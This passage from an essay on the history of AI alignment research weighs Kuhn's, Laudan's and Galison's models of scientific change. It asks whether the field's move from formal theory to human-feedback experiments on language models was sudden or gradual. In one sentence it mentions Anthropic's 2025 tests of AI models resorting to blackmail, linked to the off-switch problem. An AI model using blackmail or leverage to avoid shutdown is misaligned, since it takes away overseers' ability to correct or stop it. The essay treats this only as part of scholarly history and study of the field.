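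Writers on alignment can make the same mistake with 2016 by asking whether MIRI was committed to theory or to machine learning that summer, when half its team was working on each. Christiano thought AGI might come from known methods, but also that researchers needed better ideas before they knew which experiments to run. If a historian classes him as an experimentalist because of what he did in 2017, his change of direction looks more sudden than the documents show.

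### Aims, methods and systems

In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that a science's theories, methods and aims need not all change at once. Scientists can change one while keeping the others, which give them grounds for judging the change. According to Laudan, a series of such steps looks like one leap when a historian compares only the beginning and the end. *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* calls several of his criticisms of Kuhn excellent.

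Alignment researchers had few agreed theories to replace, so the systems they studied are a more useful third element here. The table gives the years when the new version first appeared in alignment work.

| Element | Around 2014 | By 2022 | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A formal explanation of why a very capable system can be trusted | Evidence that a new system is better aligned than earlier ones | Partly in 2016, stated openly in 2018 |
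| Method | Definitions and proofs | Experiments, often with human judges | Called for in 2016, in use by 2017 |
| System studied | Idealised agents | Language models | Deep RL agents in 2017, GPT-2 in 2019 |

Comparing the second and third columns makes the change look sudden, because every item on the list is different. The documents in between show smaller steps. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues' machine-learning agenda for MIRI changed the kind of system under discussion but kept the demand for guarantees. In 2018, Leike and colleagues lowered the aim but kept the method and systems of 2017. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues changed the system but kept the method.

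The largest step came between 2014 and 2017. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games, they took up a new method and new systems at once, and they did not ask for a proof that the result was safe. This fits Kuhn's picture better than Laudan's. But many of the researchers came from machine learning, where people already trained agents on Atari games, so most of what they did was new only to alignment.

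Treating these steps as one community changing its mind is also a problem, because Taylor and colleagues, Leike and colleagues, and Ziegler and colleagues were different groups. Most of the people who made the later steps had never worked on the theory-first programme, and MIRI, which had, never took up the method of 2017. The table describes the field's published work, but confirming Laudan's account of how scientists reason would require a series of steps within single careers. Christiano's career fits that account fairly well. Laudan's general claim has a limit too, because past examples of gradual change cannot prove that a science never changes all at once.

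Galison went further in *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of particle physics. He argued that theory, experiment and instruments each have their own history, with breaks at different times. He compared them to rows of bricks, which make a stronger wall when their joints don't line up. When theory changes, physicists can carry on with familiar instruments and experiments.

Dating theory, experiment and instruments separately gives at least three breaks in alignment research. The break in theory came in November 2016, when Christiano's argument directed attention to trained networks. The break in experiment came in June 2017, while much of the theory continued as before. The important change in instruments was access to large language models, which researchers inside OpenAI had in 2019 and many outsiders got only after GPT-3. Human feedback was already an established method by then, so experimental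 work continued with it through that change.

Galison's account of physics fits alignment less closely than it seems to. He was writing about physicists who specialised in theory, experiment or instruments and had different training. In alignment, the same few people often did two of these jobs, and Christiano helped to make all three breaks. The instruments are also unusual because companies built them to sell. But the breaks in theory, experiment and instruments still fall in different years, so a historian who picks one date for the whole field is in effect dating only one of the three.

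### The same facts told in two ways

The same events can fit either a sudden or a gradual account of the change: the call for experiments in June 2016, the human-feedback experiments of 2017 to 2022, the releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, and the jump in safety papers in 2024.

To get a gradual story, a historian starts from the first appearance of the new work:

1. The story begins in June 2016, when almost nobody in alignment was running experiments.
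2. Its main characters are the researchers who did the new work, so each event leads to the next through people or methods.
3. Each event is compared with the one before it, so the GPT-2 experiment looks like the Atari experiments moved to text, and InstructGPT looks like the same thing on a larger scale.
4. ChatGPT appears near the end, six years and five months later, as a product built partly on work that had gone on throughout.

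A sudden story needs only different choices at each step:

1. The story begins in November 2022, with an event that everybody remembers.
2. Its main characters are the public, the press and the people who joined the field afterwards.
3. Everything earlier becomes "before" and everything later becomes "after". The historian picks a typical example of each, perhaps MIRI's 2014 agenda and a 2024 conference paper on language models.
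4. The examples have almost nothing in common, and the historian puts the whole difference down to the event between them.

The dates in both stories are correct, but the sudden one depends on step 3, where grouping the years creates a jump whether or not one occurred. In the invented series used earlier to test for a break, the share of experimental papers rose smoothly, at 4, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 96 per cent. If a historian picked one year as the turning point and averaged the years on each side, the two averages would make this smooth rise look sudden.

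| Turning point placed after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4% | 58% |
| Year 3 | 13% | 78% |
| Year 5 | 33% | 93% |

The series has no sudden jump, but splitting it at any of the dates gives a before-and-after difference of more than 50 percentage points. A large difference between the years before and after ChatGPT is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT caused the change.

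The gradual account is also biased. A historian who follows only the people whose work led to InstructGPT gets a neat sequence but mostly leaves out everyone else, including theorists who kept working throughout and people who entered the field in 2023. If most of the field's members arrived at the end, the change could be slow for the pioneers and very fast for the field as a whole.

A single date can't show how fast the change happened, because that depends on when it began and when it ended. People who say "2022" often use one day for both. Choosing 2016 can also make the change look sudden, because only a year passed between the call for experiments and the experiments on human feedback. The change can look gradual if ChatGPT is treated as its end. Calling the change sudden in November 2022 implies that most of it happened within a short time of that date. That claim is weak for the methods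 and the systems studied, which had already changed at the leading laboratories. It is stronger for the number of people and papers, though the jump in conference papers appears more than a year later.

Kuhn labelled long episodes with a single name, such as Newton or Franklin, and called his own habit an "unfortunate simplification". "The ChatGPT moment" also gives a long episode a single name.

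### Revolutions that last for generations

A gradual change from 2016 to 2022 could still be a revolution in Kuhn's sense, because Kuhn never said revolutions were quick. Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death. Newton's physics took more than half a century after the *Principia* to win general acceptance, particularly on the European continent. Chemists were much faster, and few of them hesitated more than a decade before preferring Lavoisier's theory to Priestley's. Six years is short by these standards.

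The objection is correct, so how long the change took can't show whether it was a Kuhnian revolution. Kuhn thought that individual scientists changed their view all at once, as when a viewer suddenly sees a picture differently, and could not do it one step at a time. A community changes more slowly, with a few members converting at a time until the last opponents have died. A historian looking for a Kuhnian revolution in alignment should therefore ask what happened to individuals, and whether the two sides could still understand each other.

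Some of the evidence fits Kuhn's claim that old words change their meaning in a revolution. In his example, people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved were not simply wrong, because by "earth" they partly meant something that stays still. MIRI's 2014 agenda reserved the word "aligned" for smarter-than-human systems, but by 2022 people were applying it to a more obedient GPT-3. Someone using the 2014 definition could easily have thought it absurd for OpenAI to claim that it had made a model "more aligned".

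Kuhn also expected the two sides to disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many people rejected Newton's dynamics because it did not explain what causes gravity. Physicists stopped asking once they accepted it, though general relativity later gave an answer. Similarly, *Concrete Problems* left out the question of how an agent can trust a smarter successor, which had been central for MIRI. Christiano and MIRI researchers could not settle their 2016 dispute over prosaic alignment partly because they wanted different things from a solution.

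But the two sides did understand each other. Christiano could state MIRI's objection and take it seriously, and the two agendas of 2016 overlapped. Researchers also kept working on some of the old questions. Anthropic's blackmail tests of 2025, for example, still dealt with the off-switch problem of 2014. Kuhn accepted that lost questions could return, but the same community had never stopped asking these.

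Theory-first work was also not in crisis before the alternative appeared. MIRI rated its own theoretical research as going well in 2016, and the failure its leaders acknowledged in 2020 concerned a later programme. Interest in trained networks grew because deep learning was succeeding elsewhere, in programs such as AlphaGo. Critics of Kuhn's account of the quantum also pointed to the lack of a crisis, so its absence in alignment may show a fault in Kuhn's model and does not prove that alignment had no revolution.

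Kuhn acknowledged in his preface that, apart from brief asides, he had left out technological advances and social and economic conditions. He thought that including them would not change his main theses. Any history of alignment research would have to cover them at length, as deep learning's role shows, because alignment researchers depend on systems that other people build, often for profit.

### Was there an earlier paradigm to overthrow?

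Kuhn reserved "revolution" for the replacement of one paradigm by another. If alignment researchers had no paradigm before 2016, the change was the formation of their first. They often call their field "preparadigmatic".

In Kuhn's account, a young science has competing schools, each of which starts again from first principles. Eighteenth-century students of electricity disagreed about its basic effects. Some took attraction and the generation of electricity by rubbing as fundamental and treated repulsion as a side effect, while others gave attraction and repulsion equal weight. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and their attempts to bottle it produced the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge that none of these theories explained well. Benjamin Franklin's theory explained the jar, and most of the next generation adopted his theory, although it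 could not account for why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

The alignment field of 2014 to 2016 looks a little like the competing schools Kuhn describes. MIRI's researchers and machine-learning researchers working on reward and safe exploration had different ideas of the basic problem. A group that believed in learning from people then produced a striking model trained with human feedback, which the other groups had to take seriously. Afterwards the older school became less important. Kuhn says that some members of such a school convert, while others continue in isolation or join another group, often in a philosophy department. Theory-first researchers who left MIRI and carried on elsewhere fit this description fairly well.

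If this is right, the change may have been both sudden and gradual. A first paradigm can appear quickly, when an achievement wins over newcomers, but Kuhn says that the older schools disappear gradually. In alignment research, the achievement might be dated to 2017 or 2022, and the older schools could still be disappearing.

One reply is that the older work did have something like a paradigm. Soares and Fallenstein used Shannon's description of an ideal chess player as a model achievement, which showed their readers what a good solution should look like. Kuhn called his distinction between the pre- and post-paradigm periods "much too schematic", because each competing school in the earlier period is guided by something resembling a paradigm. He also thought that two paradigms could, in rare cases, coexist peacefully. On this view, MIRI had a small paradigm, and other researchers built a larger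 one beside it without overthrowing it.

The other reply is that the field still has no paradigm. Franklin's theory explained the Leyden jar well enough to satisfy nearly all electricians, but alignment researchers have no comparable theory of when human feedback will work on stronger systems. Ngo's phrase "partial paradigm shift" reflects a similar doubt. If the field has no paradigm, then one school has grown much larger than the others, which can happen at any speed and can be described without Kuhn's terms.

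Part of the disagreement is about what a paradigm is. Potters contrasts two readings from the philosopher Joseph Rouse. On the first, a paradigm is a set of beliefs about the world that everyone in a field accepts. On the second, it is an achievement whose methods scientists learn to copy and extend, even if they disagree about what it means. Potters prefers the second for Kuhn's account of Planck, who borrowed Boltzmann's mathematics without settling what it implied about Planck's own oscillators.

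If a paradigm requires shared beliefs, alignment has none, since its researchers disagree about whether current methods can make a superintelligent system safe. The human-feedback experiments do qualify if a shared practice is enough, because people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic learned the procedure and applied it to new tasks, whatever they thought of its long-term prospects. A practice spreads as people learn it and change jobs, so a historian who follows it is more likely to describe a gradual change. Shared beliefs are harder to trace, and a historian who looks for them is more likely to report a sudden conversion.

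Kuhn's terms may also fit badly because alignment has a practical goal. Physicists can disagree about what counts as an explanation. Alignment researchers mostly want the same result, a powerful system that does what people intend, and argue about how to get there. The difference is one of degree, because they did disagree about how much certainty to demand. Kuhn made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet a social need. He wrote that the arrival of specialist journals and societies usually goes with a first paradigm in the natural sciences, but not in those fields. The institutes and teams that opened after 2015 are therefore weak evidence that alignment acquired a first paradigm.

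### Newcomers and converts

A community can also change even if few of its members change their minds. Suppose a field has 20 theorists. Five take up experiments, and 80 new people arrive who have only ever done experiments. Experimenters are now 85 of 100, but three-quarters of the original theorists still do theory, so it would be misleading to say that the field converted. In the counts of conference papers, theory was outgrown more than abandoned, as one would expect if newcomers made most of the difference.

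Kuhn would not have thought this a serious problem for a revolution, because recruitment is one of the normal ways a community changes its paradigm. He quoted Darwin, who did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and put his hopes in young ones, and Planck, who thought a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die.

However, Darwin hoped that young naturalists would "view both sides of the question with impartiality", whereas many newcomers to alignment after 2020 came from machine learning and may never have studied the arguments for working on theory first. If so, they did not choose between two paradigms. The conversions also have not all gone in the same direction. Ngo, for example, later supported agent foundations.

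The two processes also run at different speeds. An employer with enough money can hire 80 experimenters in a year, while a researcher may take several years to give up a programme, as MIRI's leaders did. The majority of the field could therefore shift suddenly even if individual researchers changed their minds slowly, and the accounts that date the change to 2022 and to 2016 could both be right about what they describe.

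Kuhn thought that a scientific revolution should change which earlier works scientists cite, and that historians could look for this shift. Citations might therefore show whether established alignment researchers converted to machine learning or newcomers brought it into the field. A researcher could track the reference lists in later papers by everybody who published theory-first work before 2016. If those lists moved towards the human-feedback experiments, these researchers were converting, and the dates of the papers would show how quickly. If the lists stayed much the same while the field's references as a whole changed, newcomers had brought in the new literature.
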